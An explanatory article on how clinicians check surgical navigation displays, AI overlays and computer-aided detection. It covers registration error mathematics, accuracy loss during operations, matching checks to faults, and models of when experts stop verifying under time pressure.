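# How Experts Verify Machine Spatial Guidance Under Time Pressure, and When They Stop

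## What machine spatial guidance is and what it means to check it

Machine spatial guidance is machine output that shows a person where something is or where to act. In medicine it may be the position of an instrument on a patient's scan, a coloured outline over an artery on live video, or a mark beside a suspected tumour on an X-ray. The surgeons, radiologists and endoscopists who use this guidance remain responsible for what happens to the patient. Because the guidance is sometimes wrong, they have to decide how often to compare it with other evidence. Each comparison is a check, or verification.

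In sinus surgery, the surgeon works through the nostril with an endoscope, a thin tube that carries a camera, and watches the video on a monitor. The video shows only the surface of the cavity. The optic nerve, the carotid artery and the brain lie close behind the bone, according to *Monocular Vision-Based Endoscopic Sinus Navigation* (Soberanis-Mukul, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Without help, the surgeon has to match the video to an earlier CT scan mentally. A navigation system does part of that work. The surgeon rests the tip of a probe against the bone, and a second screen marks the tip's estimated position with crosshairs on three slices through the scan. The picture looks just as convincing if the crosshairs are a few millimetres off. US regulators have received unconfirmed reports of injuries in which one sinus system allegedly showed instruments in the wrong place, according to Reuters'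 *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The system's owner denies any causal link.

### Kinds of guidance

The sinus surgeon's screen is an example of surgical navigation. Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues (2009), in *Automation in Surgery*, describe its core parts. A scan made before the operation serves as the map. Registration aligns the scan's coordinates with the patient's body, for instance by fitting the scan to points the surgeon traces on the skin. A camera or magnetic field tracks the instruments and the patient, and a display shows the instrument's tip on the scan.

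Every displayed position depends on the registration, so the crosshairs can be in the wrong place even when the tracking works perfectly. The target registration error is the distance between the true and displayed positions at the place where the surgeon is working. Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024), in *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, measured it at 98 points in 20 patients. The average was 0.93 mm and about four-fifths of the readings were 1 mm or less, but the largest was 3 mm, twice what they consider clinically acceptable. Surgeons will usually find the system right, which is part of what makes checking it difficult.

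AI overlays on live video come from software trained to recognise anatomy. The software analyses the video as it arrives and colours in what it recognises, often with no scan and no registration. IET's *AI helps neurosurgeon remove brain tumour in world first* (2026) reports that the first such overlay in brain surgery, in London, used the live video feed instead of pre-surgery scans. In Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026), a surgeon who used a colour-coding tool in a bowel operation called it an "extra helping arm". *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* (2026) describes a system for stomach surgery that highlights organs, vessels and instruments, and that the surgeon can switch on and off at will. Smoke, splashes, camera movement and changing light make steady recognition hard, so an overlay may colour the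 wrong tissue or leave the right tissue uncoloured, even when nothing is misaligned.

The boundary between navigation and overlay is not firm. In July 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reported the US authorisation of a system for joint surgery that builds a 3D model from the patient's MRI or CT scan and lays it over the live video. Such a system needs alignment and can inherit the errors of navigation.

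Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks or scores suspicious places on a medical image. A radiologist may see a circle on a mammogram, and an endoscopist may see a box around a possible polyp as the camera moves through the bowel. The endoscopist's box is also an overlay. Navigation helps a surgeon locate something they already know to look for, whereas CAD helps a clinician decide whether there is anything to find. An image without marks can therefore suggest that there is nothing there, and the clinician may move on because of it.

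### Degrees of automation

Systems also differ in how much of the task they take over. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues class ordinary navigation as a low to medium level of information automation, in which the system helps to locate the instrument and the surgeon draws every conclusion and makes every movement. With a pointer, the surgeon also decides when to consult the system, by holding a tracked probe to the spot and looking up.

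A distance warning alerts the surgeon without having to be consulted. Before the operation, somebody outlines a structure on the scan, such as the facial nerve. During the operation, the system keeps computing the distance from the drill to that outline and sounds an alarm when the distance falls below a set limit. Unlike a pointer that nobody is consulting, a silent alarm gives the surgeon information. It suggests that the nerve is still at a safe distance, and the surgeon may drill because of that.

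Some systems go further and stop the drill. For operations on the bone behind the ear, engineers have built drills whose motor cuts out at the border of a workspace marked on the scan beforehand. This gives the machine part of the decision about where to stop. The border still depends on registration, so if the scan is 2 mm out of line, the drill may cut 2 mm into the structure it should spare, or stop 2 mm early and leave diseased bone behind. A surgeon using a pointer has at least a moment to doubt the screen before moving the hand.

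### Kinds of check

In the standard check on navigation, the surgeon puts the tracked probe on a recognisable landmark, confirms through the endoscope that it is there, and sees whether the crosshairs show the same position. In *Photon-Counting Computed Tomography of the Paranasal Sinuses Improves Intraoperative Accuracy* (2025), experienced surgeons touched one landmark towards the front of the nose and another far back, at the base of the skull, because agreement at the front does not guarantee agreement at the back. They then measured the gap between the true and displayed positions in all three planes. Allen and colleagues advise surgeons to repeat such checks throughout an operation, even with the newest equipment.

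Surgeons can also check the guidance by eye. Some operating microscopes project outlines from the scan into the surgeon's view of the brain. If the outline of a blood vessel lies beside the vessel instead of on it, the navigation is misaligned. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* (2022) reports that surgeons compared navigation with vessels on the brain's surface in 242 cases and with bony landmarks, such as the edge of the opening in the skull, in 85. This comparison takes only a glance if something recognisable is in view.

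Checking with a second instrument takes more resources and can reveal more. A Doppler probe uses ultrasound to detect flowing blood, so it can locate an artery under bone or tissue regardless of what the navigation screen shows. An X-ray during the operation shows where a screw or needle sits in relation to the skeleton. A new scan can check the result of the surgery. London Health Sciences Centre's *Novel use of portable MRI during neurosurgical procedure is a world first* (2026) describes how a team in Ontario used a portable MRI machine during pituitary surgery to see whether any tumour remained. That scan checked how much the surgeon had removed, not whether a navigation display was accurate.

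Users of CAD can check it in another way, by reading the image before they see the machine's marks, so that they have their own judgement to compare with them. A radiologist who sees the marks first may never learn what they would have found unaided.

These checks differ in how independent they are, meaning how far their evidence comes from something other than the data or sensor that produced the guidance. Doppler is independent of a CT-based display. A radiologist's first reading is independent in judgement only, since the radiologist and the software work from the same image and may both miss a tumour hidden by dense tissue. The problem is greater with overlays. In one of the stomach operations, scar tissue obscured the edge of the colon on the ordinary monitor, and the AI outlined it clearly. The overlay was most useful there because the surgeon could not see the edge well, but this also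 meant that the surgeon could do little to confirm the outline by eye. Video-based navigation, which Soberanis-Mukul and colleagues tested on recordings from eight cadavers, would bring a similar problem to sinus surgery. It computes position from the endoscope's own video instead of using an external tracker, so an obscured lens could mislead the system and also prevent the surgeon from noticing the error.

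### Complacency and automation bias

The two main terms for failures of checking, complacency and automation bias, come from research on pilots and industrial operators. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Infrequent checks alone do not prove complacency, since a surgeon who rarely tests a very reliable system before a harmless step may be using time well. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of one's own search and judgement. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues apply both ideas to the operating room. Complacent surgeons may fail to notice, for example, that the system has loaded another patient's scan. Surgeons with automation bias follow the display even when the endoscopic image contradicts it.

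A commission error is a wrong action that a person takes because the machine's output suggested it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. An omission error occurs when a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that CAD left unmarked.

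Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, which matters a good deal for spatial guidance. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Their example of the weak form comes from an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. Wrong advice from the software increased both omission and commission errors, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

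An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues illustrates the strong form of the bias. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. Doing so improved 29 estimates and spoiled 38 that had been right. Those 38, about 7% of all the assisted estimates, showed the bias.

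One may object that this is not bias, because an expert who is unsure and has seen the AI do well has some reason to defer to it, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user feels. That works as a definition, but it makes strong bias hard to identify in a single case. When the pathologists deferred, they made 29 changes for the better and 38 for the worse, a small net loss, and none of them could have known beforehand which kind a given change would be. The distinction between weak and strong bias is easier to defend on practical grounds, because simpler or compulsory checks may correct the weak form but will do little for a surgeon who has seen the mismatch and still believes the screen.

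An error counts as either form only if the contrary evidence was accessible. For Jovchevski and colleagues, this means that someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised the conflict with proper effort. If design or workload made the evidence unreasonably hard to reach, they do not call the error automation bias. Time pressure can therefore lead people to skip a check they could have made, or it can leave them no reasonable chance to make it, in which case the fault lies with whoever arranged the work.

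### Where time pressure comes from

A deadline limits the time for the whole task. In surgery, the patient can stay under anaesthetic only so long, or the next operation is due, so time spent checking a landmark leaves less for everything else. The expert can still choose which checks to keep and may save them for the dangerous steps. Navigation can itself add to the time pressure. In a survey by Bahner-Heyne and colleagues, 213 German surgeons on average rated time pressure as higher with navigation than without it, probably because the system adds steps to the operation.

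When a scene changes quickly, the evidence needed for a check may be available only briefly. A polyp may slip behind a fold of the bowel within seconds, and bleeding can cover the landmark that a surgeon meant to touch. Even with hours left, the expert may not have time for the check unless they can hold the camera still or bring the view back.

A long worklist creates time pressure even when no single case is urgent. A radiologist with 150 scans to read can spend another twenty seconds on any one of them, but doing so on every scan adds fifty minutes. Skipping any one check looks harmless at the time. Findings about one of these situations need not hold for the others. For example, an experiment with a countdown clock provides little evidence about how a radiologist reads the four-hundredth mammogram of the week.

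### How researchers measure checking

The most direct way to measure checking is to count how often a participant opens the raw data behind a recommendation or touches a landmark with the probe. Software can log these acts exactly, but the count omits comparisons that an experienced surgeon makes by eye. It also treats a landmark touched out of habit, by someone who barely looks at the result, as a full check.

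Eye tracking fills part of that gap by recording where people look and for how long. A radiologist whose gaze never lands on an unmarked tumour has not examined it. But looking at something is weaker evidence of having examined it, because people can look straight at a thing and fail to take it in. Someone who looks at the navigation screen for a long time may be checking the display or relying on it.

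Researchers can also plant errors, for example by shifting an overlay or marking healthy tissue, and see whether participants notice, which is what matters most for the patient. But a participant may check carefully and still miss a small shift, or may notice a large one without deliberately checking. Unless the researchers recorded what the surgeon consulted, they also can't tell whether a surgeon who missed an error never looked at the contrary evidence or looked and dismissed it, which are different kinds of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors discount what they have seen or fail to take it in. Frequent planted errors also teach participants to be suspicious, whereas serious faults may be rare in a hospital.

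Self-report is the easiest measure of checking to collect, but the least direct. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues asked surgeons whether they usually recheck the system during long operations and before risky steps, and whether they would believe the display or their own assessment if the two conflicted. Surgeons can report what they regard as their usual practice, including checks that no log would record. But their answers depend on memory and may be biased, because few professionals like to describe themselves as careless.

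The measures can therefore disagree even when none is faulty, and the choice of measure can determine what a study finds about time pressure. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. But when experts followed wrong advice, their estimates were considerably worse under time pressure than without it. A researcher who counted only how often experts followed wrong advice would have concluded that time pressure made no difference.

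## How navigation displays go wrong and which checks catch it

A check can catch a navigation error only if the error changes something the surgeon is comparing, so the usefulness of a check depends on where the error came from. For example, touching bone with a probe cannot reveal that the brain has sunk a few millimetres since the scan.

### Where the errors come from

Registration often starts from fiducials, reference points that can be found on both the scan and the patient. They may be screws in the skull, stickers on the skin or natural landmarks such as the corner of the eye. The surgeon touches each one with a tracked probe, and the software pairs that position with the same point on the scan. Neither position is exact, and the distance between a point's true and recorded positions is its localisation error. *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery* found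 localisation errors of 0.5 to 2.0 mm on the scan and 1.6 to 3.0 mm on the patient in 12 brain operations.

Skin adds to the error because it slides over the bone. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality* notes that padding or headphones can push it aside during the scan. On the operating table, gravity and the head clamp pull it in other directions. *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* (Frisk, Jensdottir and colleagues, 2024) reports that most commercial systems match the surface of the face to the scan. These systems therefore depend on the skin. *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy* (Furuse, Ikeda and colleagues, 2023) reports the error measured at markers on the side of the head. After surface matching, it was 8.95 mm in patients lying on their side and 13.9 mm in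 patients lying face down. When the system used a new scan of the patient in the operating position, the errors were 3.8 mm and 4.5 mm.

Once the software has its pairs of points, it finds the single shift and rotation that minimize the sum of the squared distances between them. It then applies them to the whole scan, including places far from any fiducial. A slight rotation error does little harm near the fiducials but more farther away. Grauvogel, Engelskirchen and colleagues (2017), in *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration*, measured this on 3D-printed skulls registered with a mask of small lights on the face. The average error was 0.60 mm in the middle of the face but 1.32 mm at the clivus, a slope of bone deep in the skull base. The average over the whole skull was 0.92 mm, which was too high for the middle of the face and too low for the clivus.

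After registration, the displayed positions depend on the reference frame, a small array of reflective balls on the head clamp or the bone. The camera tracks both the frame and the instrument, and the software calculates the instrument's position relative to the frame. Staff can therefore move the camera during an operation without causing errors, as Mezger, Jendrewski and Bartels (2013) explain in *Navigation in surgery*. But if someone knocks the frame, the software treats the movement as the patient's, and the displayed positions are wrong from then on. The error from a twist grows with distance from the frame, and a twist of one degree shifts a point 200 mm away by about 3.5 mm.

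The tracking itself adds less error, at least in bench tests. *Accuracy and Precision of a Surgical Navigation System* (2017) describes tests on a machined grid in which moving the camera back from 150 cm to 247 cm raised the error by about half. Covering some of the infrared markers roughly doubled the scatter of repeated readings, and the software did not display how many markers the camera detected.

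The patient's tissue can also move. When a surgeon opens the skull, drains fluid or removes part of a tumour, the brain may sag or swell, which surgeons call brain shift. The scan still shows the brain's earlier position, so the registration can be accurate for the skull but several millimetres off for the tumour.

Navigation errors don't make the screen look any less sharp. To place the crosshairs, the software takes the measured position of the probe's tip, applies the stored shift and rotation, and marks the result on the scan. It draws one sharp point whether the stored values are right or wrong, and the scan was taken earlier, so it stays crisp whatever happens to the patient afterward. *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) quotes the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett, who found it unsurprising that surgeons trust what the screen shows them, given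 such crisp images.

### What the accuracy figure means

Systems that use fiducials typically display one accuracy figure, the fiducial registration error (FRE). This is the root-mean-square distance that remains between matching points on the scan and the patient after the two are fitted together. But the surgeon needs to know the target registration error (TRE), the error at the surgical site, which the software cannot measure because the target's true position is unknown.

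Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Predicting error in rigid-body, point-based registration*, worked out how both errors depend on the fiducial localisation error (FLE). They assumed that localisation errors are random, independent and equally large at every point and in every direction. The expected squared FRE is then the expected squared localisation error times one minus two over the number of points, N:

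⟨FRE²⟩ = (1 − 2/N) × ⟨FLE²⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over many registrations. The expected squared TRE is, to a close approximation, the expected squared localisation error over N, times one plus a third of a sum over three axes:

⟨TRE²⟩ = (⟨FLE²⟩ / N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

The axes are the principal axes of the set of fiducials, which cross at its centre. For each axis, d is the target's distance from that axis, and f is the fiducials' root-mean-square distance from it, which measures their spread.

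N points have 3N coordinates, each with its own error. The fit can adjust six things (a shift in three directions and a rotation about three axes), so it absorbs six of the 3N independent pieces of error and leaves the rest as visible misfit. Six out of 3N is 2/N, which is the fraction missing from the FRE. The absorbed error makes the fitted shift and rotation slightly wrong, and this produces the TRE. The error in the shift displaces every target equally, while the error in the rotation displaces a target more the farther it lies from the axis. Widely spread fiducials reduce the rotation's effect because they constrain the rotation more tightly.

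Suppose the localisation error is 2 mm and there are six fiducials with a spread of 50 mm about each axis. The expected FRE is 1.63 mm wherever the target lies, while the expected TRE is 0.82 mm at the centre of the fiducials. A target 100 mm from the centre along one axis lies on that axis and is 100 mm from each of the other two, so the sum in the brackets is 0 + 4 + 4 and the expected TRE is 1.56 mm. The table compares this case with some variations. All its figures are root-mean-square values, and the last row assumes that the frame slides without turning.

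| Arrangement (localisation error 2 mm) | FRE | TRE at the centre | TRE 100 mm along one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, spread 50 mm | 1.63 mm | 0.82 mm | 1.56 mm |
| 6 points, spread 25 mm | 1.63 mm | 0.82 mm | 2.79 mm |
| 4 points, spread 50 mm | 1.41 mm | 1.00 mm | 1.91 mm |
| 12 points, spread 50 mm | 1.83 mm | 0.58 mm | 1.11 mm |
| 6 points, spread 50 mm, frame moves 5 mm after registration | 1.63 mm | 5.07 mm | 5.24 mm |

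Using twelve registration points instead of four makes the guidance more accurate, even though it raises the displayed fiducial registration error (FRE). Placing the points close together makes the guidance less accurate far from them but does not change the FRE. The AO Foundation, a bone surgeons' organisation, therefore advises using as many points as possible, placed as far apart as possible. Knocking the reference frame after registration does not change the FRE either, because the software calculated it from positions recorded before the knock.

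Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved to a first approximation that a low FRE in a given registration does not predict a low TRE in that registration, even with the same equipment and the same arrangement of points. The part of the error that the fit absorbs is statistically independent of the part it leaves behind as visible misfit, so the size of the misfit carries no information about the error at the target. Simulations without the approximation gave the same result. In one set of 100,000 registrations, with four fiducials on top of the head and a target near the skull base, the correlation was 0.004. Fitzpatrick concluded that surgeons should stop using the fit to judge an individual patient's registration.

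The proof holds only for a fixed level of localisation error. When Fitzpatrick pooled simulations with four different levels, FRE and TRE rose together, which may be why so many people believe the two are linked. If a team rushes and touches the points carelessly, both errors will tend to be larger. A very high FRE is therefore a useful warning that a fiducial has moved or that the system is faulty, but an unusually low FRE gives a surgeon no reason to cut closer to an artery.

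The FRE misses any error that all the points share, even when it is used only as a warning. Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated*, added the same offset to every fiducial in about 200 simulated registrations. The average TRE rose, but the FRE stayed about the same. A badly calibrated probe can have this effect because it misplaces every point the surgeon touches.

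Trying to lower the fiducial registration error (FRE) can make registration less accurate. Medtronic's StealthStation navigation system marks the fiducial that fits worst as "Marginal", which may tempt the surgeon to drop it and fit again. In 1,000 registrations that Fitzpatrick simulated, dropping the worst point lowered the average FRE but raised the average target registration error (TRE). Nobody had proved that this must always happen, but every simulation gave the same result. *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration* (Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer, 1998) had already found that registration is generally least accurate near the fiducials that fit best. A fiducial far from the others pulls the fit towards itself, so its error goes into the rotation instead of showing up as misfit.

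The TRE formula could supply a more useful figure, the error to expect at the target. Perwög, Bardosi and Freysinger (2017), in *Experimental validation of predicted application accuracies for computer-assisted (CAS) intraoperative navigation*, compared several such predictions with measurements on a plastic skull, an anatomical specimen and a volunteer. Most predictions fell within the 68% confidence interval of the measured error. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes a prototype that draws a region of 95% confidence around the instrument's tip. The region shows uncertainty that a single point omits, but its size depends on an assumed localisation error and a frame that has not moved, so it would stay small after the frame was knocked. It is also unclear how much a better figure would help. Thompson and colleagues had students plan simulated tumour treatments using different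 error figures. The students scored best when they knew the actual TRE, which no surgeon can know, but there were only 100 treatments and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### How much accuracy operations lose

In *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013) measured navigation error at set stages of 55 consecutive brain operations. The error averaged 2.9 mm at the bridge of the nose just after registration. Putting on the surgical drapes added an average of 2.7 mm, attaching the skin retractors 1.2 mm, and opening the skull 1.0 mm. The loss of accuracy also grew with time, from 1.3 mm after half an hour to 4.4 mm after five and a half hours. The team took these later readings at fixed points on the head clamp and the bone, so any movement of the brain would add to the error.

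Better registration has not solved the problem. In 22 tumour operations, Frisk and colleagues registered patients with a scan on the operating table and measured the error at small screws in the skull. The error averaged 1.0 mm before draping, 2.9 mm after draping and 4.1 mm at the end. Their abstract reports no significant decline in accuracy during surgery, and neither increase was significant by itself, but the total increase clearly was. About half of the average rise at draping came from one patient, whose error grew by 21 mm, most likely because staff had remounted the frame wrongly over the drapes. The surgical team noticed and stopped using navigation. Other patients may have had smaller versions of the same fault, which would be much harder to notice.

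Perwög and colleagues missed such a fault themselves while measuring accuracy. When they re-examined data they had already published results from, they found that points on the anatomical specimen had shifted by up to 2 mm in each direction during two of the repetitions. Points on the volunteer had shifted by up to 10 mm. Tape had held the volunteer's head to the table, a common practice in their hospital, and nobody had seen the head or the setup move.

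A millimetre of registration error can determine whether a navigated drill damages a nerve. Hofer, Dittrich and colleagues (2010), in *The influence of various registration procedures upon surgical accuracy*, had inexperienced people mill cavities in artificial ear bones with a drill under navigation control. When they registered the model with a bow on the upper jaw, the largest registration error was 1.73 mm and the drill damaged the facial nerve in 5 of 20 cases. When they used four small screws, the largest error was 0.93 mm and the nerve was never damaged. Because the study used novices and model bones, its damage rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

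### Matching the check to the fault

The table below sets out which checks can reveal each fault and which can miss it.

| Fault | Effect on the displayed FRE | A check that can reveal it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in locating the fiducials | Unrelated to the error at the target | Touching a landmark near the target that played no part in registration | Touching the fiducials again |
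| Skin that has slid since the scan | Often small | Touching bone or a screw near the target | Touching the same patch of skin |
| An offset in the probe | None if all points share it | Touching a landmark with a different tracked instrument | Touching it with the same probe at the same angle |
| A frame that moves after registration | None | Touching any fixed landmark afterwards | Any check from before the movement |
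| Brain shift | None | Ultrasound, a new scan, or comparing an overlay with visible vessels | Touching bone |

A surgeon can sometimes tell these faults apart by checking both the vessels on the brain's surface and the bone. If the vessels are out of line with the display but the bone is not, the brain has probably moved. If both are off by the same amount and in the same direction, the frame or the registration is more likely at fault. In *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies*, the vessels were out of line with the overlay in 43 of 242 cases, and the bone in 2 of 85. Brain shift, which the bone check cannot detect, probably explains part of the difference. But in some of the bone cases, the team had registered the patient after opening the skull, which left less time for errors to develop.

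Where the surgeon checks the registration matters as much as how, because agreement on the face is weak evidence of accuracy at the back of the head. Frisk and colleagues also registered each patient by surface matching, and verified the result on anatomical landmarks before accepting it. The error at the screws beside the planned incision then averaged 6.6 mm and reached 12.4 mm. Some of this, perhaps 1.7 mm, came from combining two kinds of scan for the measurement, and three of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the rival method. Even so, errors of several millimetres had passed an ordinary landmark check.

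A check can also miss errors in one direction. If a sinus surgeon touches the bony roof of the sinus from below and the crosshairs show the instrument's tip on the roof, that rules out a large vertical error. But where the roof is nearly flat, the crosshairs could be 3 mm too far forward and still lie on it, and the surgeon would see nothing wrong before moving back towards the optic nerve. With an outline in the microscope, the surgeon can see a sideways error at once, but an error in depth hardly changes the picture because it runs along the line of sight. Adjusting the outline by hand doesn't correct depth either, since the surgeon can slide and turn it only within the plane in focus. The surgeon then has to test the correction with a pointer.

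These blind directions matter in practice because some tracking errors are larger in one direction than in others. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the error of optical trackers is about three times as large towards and away from the camera as across its view. The best landmarks are small and distinct in every direction, such as the slot in a screw head, a notch in the bone or the fork of a vessel. If there isn't one, the surgeon can touch two surfaces that face different ways.

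Researchers can make the same mistake when they measure accuracy. Yang, Necker and colleagues (2025), in *Markerless Augmented Reality Registration for Surgical Guidance*, tested a headset that draws anatomy over the patient during live surgery and found a median error of 3.9 mm. They tested it on points that the registration had not used. But they measured the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, so an overlay that had slid down a smooth shin could still score well.

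One way to make a check independent is to use points that were not used for the registration. Perwög and colleagues describe touching the fiducials again as normal practice for verifying a registration. This reveals a frame that has moved since registration, but it is a poor test of the registration itself, because the software set the shift and rotation to make those points agree.

An error in the probe's tip position can go unnoticed in a similar way. If the tip is 2 mm from where the software places it, registering the patient with that probe builds the offset into the registration. When the surgeon then touches a landmark with the same probe at the same angle, the two errors cancel and the display looks right. A correctly calibrated drill would then appear 2 mm from its true position. Comparing displays that use the same registration doesn't reveal the error either. The crosshairs, the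 outline in the microscope and the distance alarm can all be wrong by the same amount, so the surgeon has to compare one of them with the patient.

Some systems let the surgeon drill small holes around the opening in the skull, record their positions, and touch them again later to restore the registration. The recorded positions include any error that built up before they were recorded. Touching the holes again can correct for later movement of the frame, but it cannot recover accuracy lost from draping or show that the brain has shifted.

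### When to repeat the check

A check also goes out of date. A test straight after registration usually comes before draping, the step at which Stieglitz and colleagues measured the largest single loss of accuracy. Repeating the test after draping, and again once the retractors are on and the skull is open, would cover the steps where they found the worst losses. Accuracy also declines gradually over hours, so long operations need further checks at set intervals or before each dangerous step. Whether each check is worth the time depends on how likely and how harmful a fault would be.

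Manufacturers' instructions follow part of this logic. In *Indications, Safety, and Warnings Stealth-Midas System*, which covers a tracked surgical drill, Medtronic tells surgeons to confirm accuracy by touching known anatomical points with the tip of the drill. They are to do this frequently during navigation, and also after decompression (relieving pressure on a structure) or distraction (pulling bones apart). This tests the instrument that will do the cutting, so a fault in the registration probe is less likely to go unnoticed. Storz, another maker of surgical equipment, warns users of its navigation system to check the instrument on several anatomical structures, which helps catch errors in directions that a check on one structure can miss.

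Medtronic's *StealthStation radiolucent articulating arm instructions* (2020) also call for checks on known points "frequently", which leaves the interval to the surgeon. A surgeon who tests the display every twenty minutes and one who tests it twice in a morning could both believe they are complying. Medtronic is more specific about failed checks, saying that the surgeon should stop using the system if the recommended steps do not restore accuracy.

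## Theories of when people check and when they stop

Theorists disagree about what determines how often surgeons check when the choice is theirs. Some see it as a sensible use of limited time. Others attribute it to competing tasks, or to the way people search for things they rarely find. Under all of these theories, people are more likely to miss a machine's errors after a long period without problems. The theories differ on which checks people drop first and what would make them resume.

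### Checking as a rational choice

A check is worth making while its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the guidance is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the time or other resources the check uses. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work. Suppose acting on a wrong display loses 200 minutes and a check catches four errors in five (d = 0.8). A one-minute check is then worthwhile if the display is wrong more than once in 160 uses.

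The surgeon has to estimate p from experience. A classic estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at one half for an untested display and falls to 1/(n + 2) after n checks have found nothing wrong.

| Clean checks so far | Estimated chance of a fault | Expected benefit of the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80 minutes |
| 10 | 8.3% | 13.3 minutes |
| 38 | 2.5% | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.6 minutes |
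| 158 | 0.6% | 1 minute |

A one-minute check stops being worth the time after 158 clean checks. If the patient is bleeding or the next operation is overdue, that minute may be worth four ordinary minutes, and the threshold falls to 38 clean checks. A surgeon who has had 100 clean checks would therefore keep checking on a calm day and skip the check on a rushed one, even though their opinion of the machine hasn't changed.

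These figures assume the display was right whenever a check found no error, but the check misses one error in five. Correcting for this changes the stopping points to 198 and 48. The stakes have a much larger effect. If L is 20,000 minutes instead of 200, the one-minute check stays worthwhile for almost 16,000 clean uses. The rule therefore predicts that people will keep checking before dangerous steps for longer than before harmless ones.

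People's starting belief about reliability also affects when they stop checking. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives a formula in which people start from a stated reliability and give it the weight of some number of observed cases. Laplace's estimate is the special case of a stated reliability of 50% with the weight of two cases. A surgeon who accepts a manufacturer's claim of 1% faults, and gives it the weight of 100 cases, would drop the one-minute check after 60 uses without a fault. For that surgeon, the four-minute check would never be worth the time.

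The person who spends time on a check may not bear the whole loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs personal gains and losses while an employer judges the results. Access to AI can make some workers in the model less valuable to the employer even though nobody is biased or misinformed. In the surgical example, a surgeon who feels only a quarter of the 200-minute loss would rationally give up the one-minute check at n = 38, which would be bad for the patient. Time pressure that made the minute count four times as much would have the same effect.

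Huang and colleagues also find abrupt switches, in which a tiny difference in the ability to detect errors separates a worker who verifies from one who does not. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds a gentler decline by letting the worker choose how long to check. The model comes from wartime search theory, in which the chance of not yet having found something shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. If k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and R is the cost of repairing it, the best checking time is

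k × ln(p / p₀), where p₀ = k / (L − R)

and zero when p is below p₀. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600. Checking then pays only when the machine is wrong in more than 0.85% of cases. At an error rate of 10% the worker should check for about 12 minutes, and at 2% for about four. Which pattern to expect probably depends on whether a shorter check is possible. A radiologist can look at a marked spot for two seconds instead of ten, but a surgeon has to pick up the probe and find the landmark or leave it alone.

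In Lijo's model, a well-informed worker checks less as the machine improves, by just enough to keep the rate of missed errors constant, until the machine's error rate falls below p₀. A constant miss rate is therefore no sign of carelessness. Overestimating the machine's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. At error rates above 8.5%, a worker who believes the machine errs ten times less often than it does loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later damage. A worker who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses about seven minutes.

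### Where the rule breaks down

Counting clean checks makes sense only if the fault rate stays constant. A software update can introduce faults that no earlier check could have found, so the surgeon should then restart the count. Drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that Stieglitz and colleagues measured, changes the fault rate even within a single operation.

Suppose a display that is working correctly has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in each minute. The chance of a fault passes 1 in 160 about six minutes after a check that finds no fault, and 1 in 40 after about 25 minutes. A surgeon who knew this would check at regular intervals, with longer gaps under time pressure, and would keep checking no matter how many checks the display passed. This follows from the same reasoning that justifies dropping checks on a stable machine, applied to one that drifts.

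The other flaw is that people who have stopped checking learn nothing more about p. After the 158th clean check, the surgeon's estimate stays near 1 in 160, so if the true rate then rises to 1 in 20, the surgeon will find out only by chance or through an injury. Trattner's theory avoids this problem because it concerns training in which learners see a correct explanation after every machine verdict, whether or not they checked it. Operating rooms rarely provide such feedback. To compensate, a surgeon would still check occasionally, even when a single check is no longer worthwhile on its own, because each check also improves later decisions.

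The rule also lets people stop checking on weak evidence. Lijo points out that the number of clean checks needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a threshold is about three divided by that threshold. For a threshold of 1 in 160, that is 478 checks, three times as many as the rule requires. Someone who stops under pressure after 38 clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 7%.

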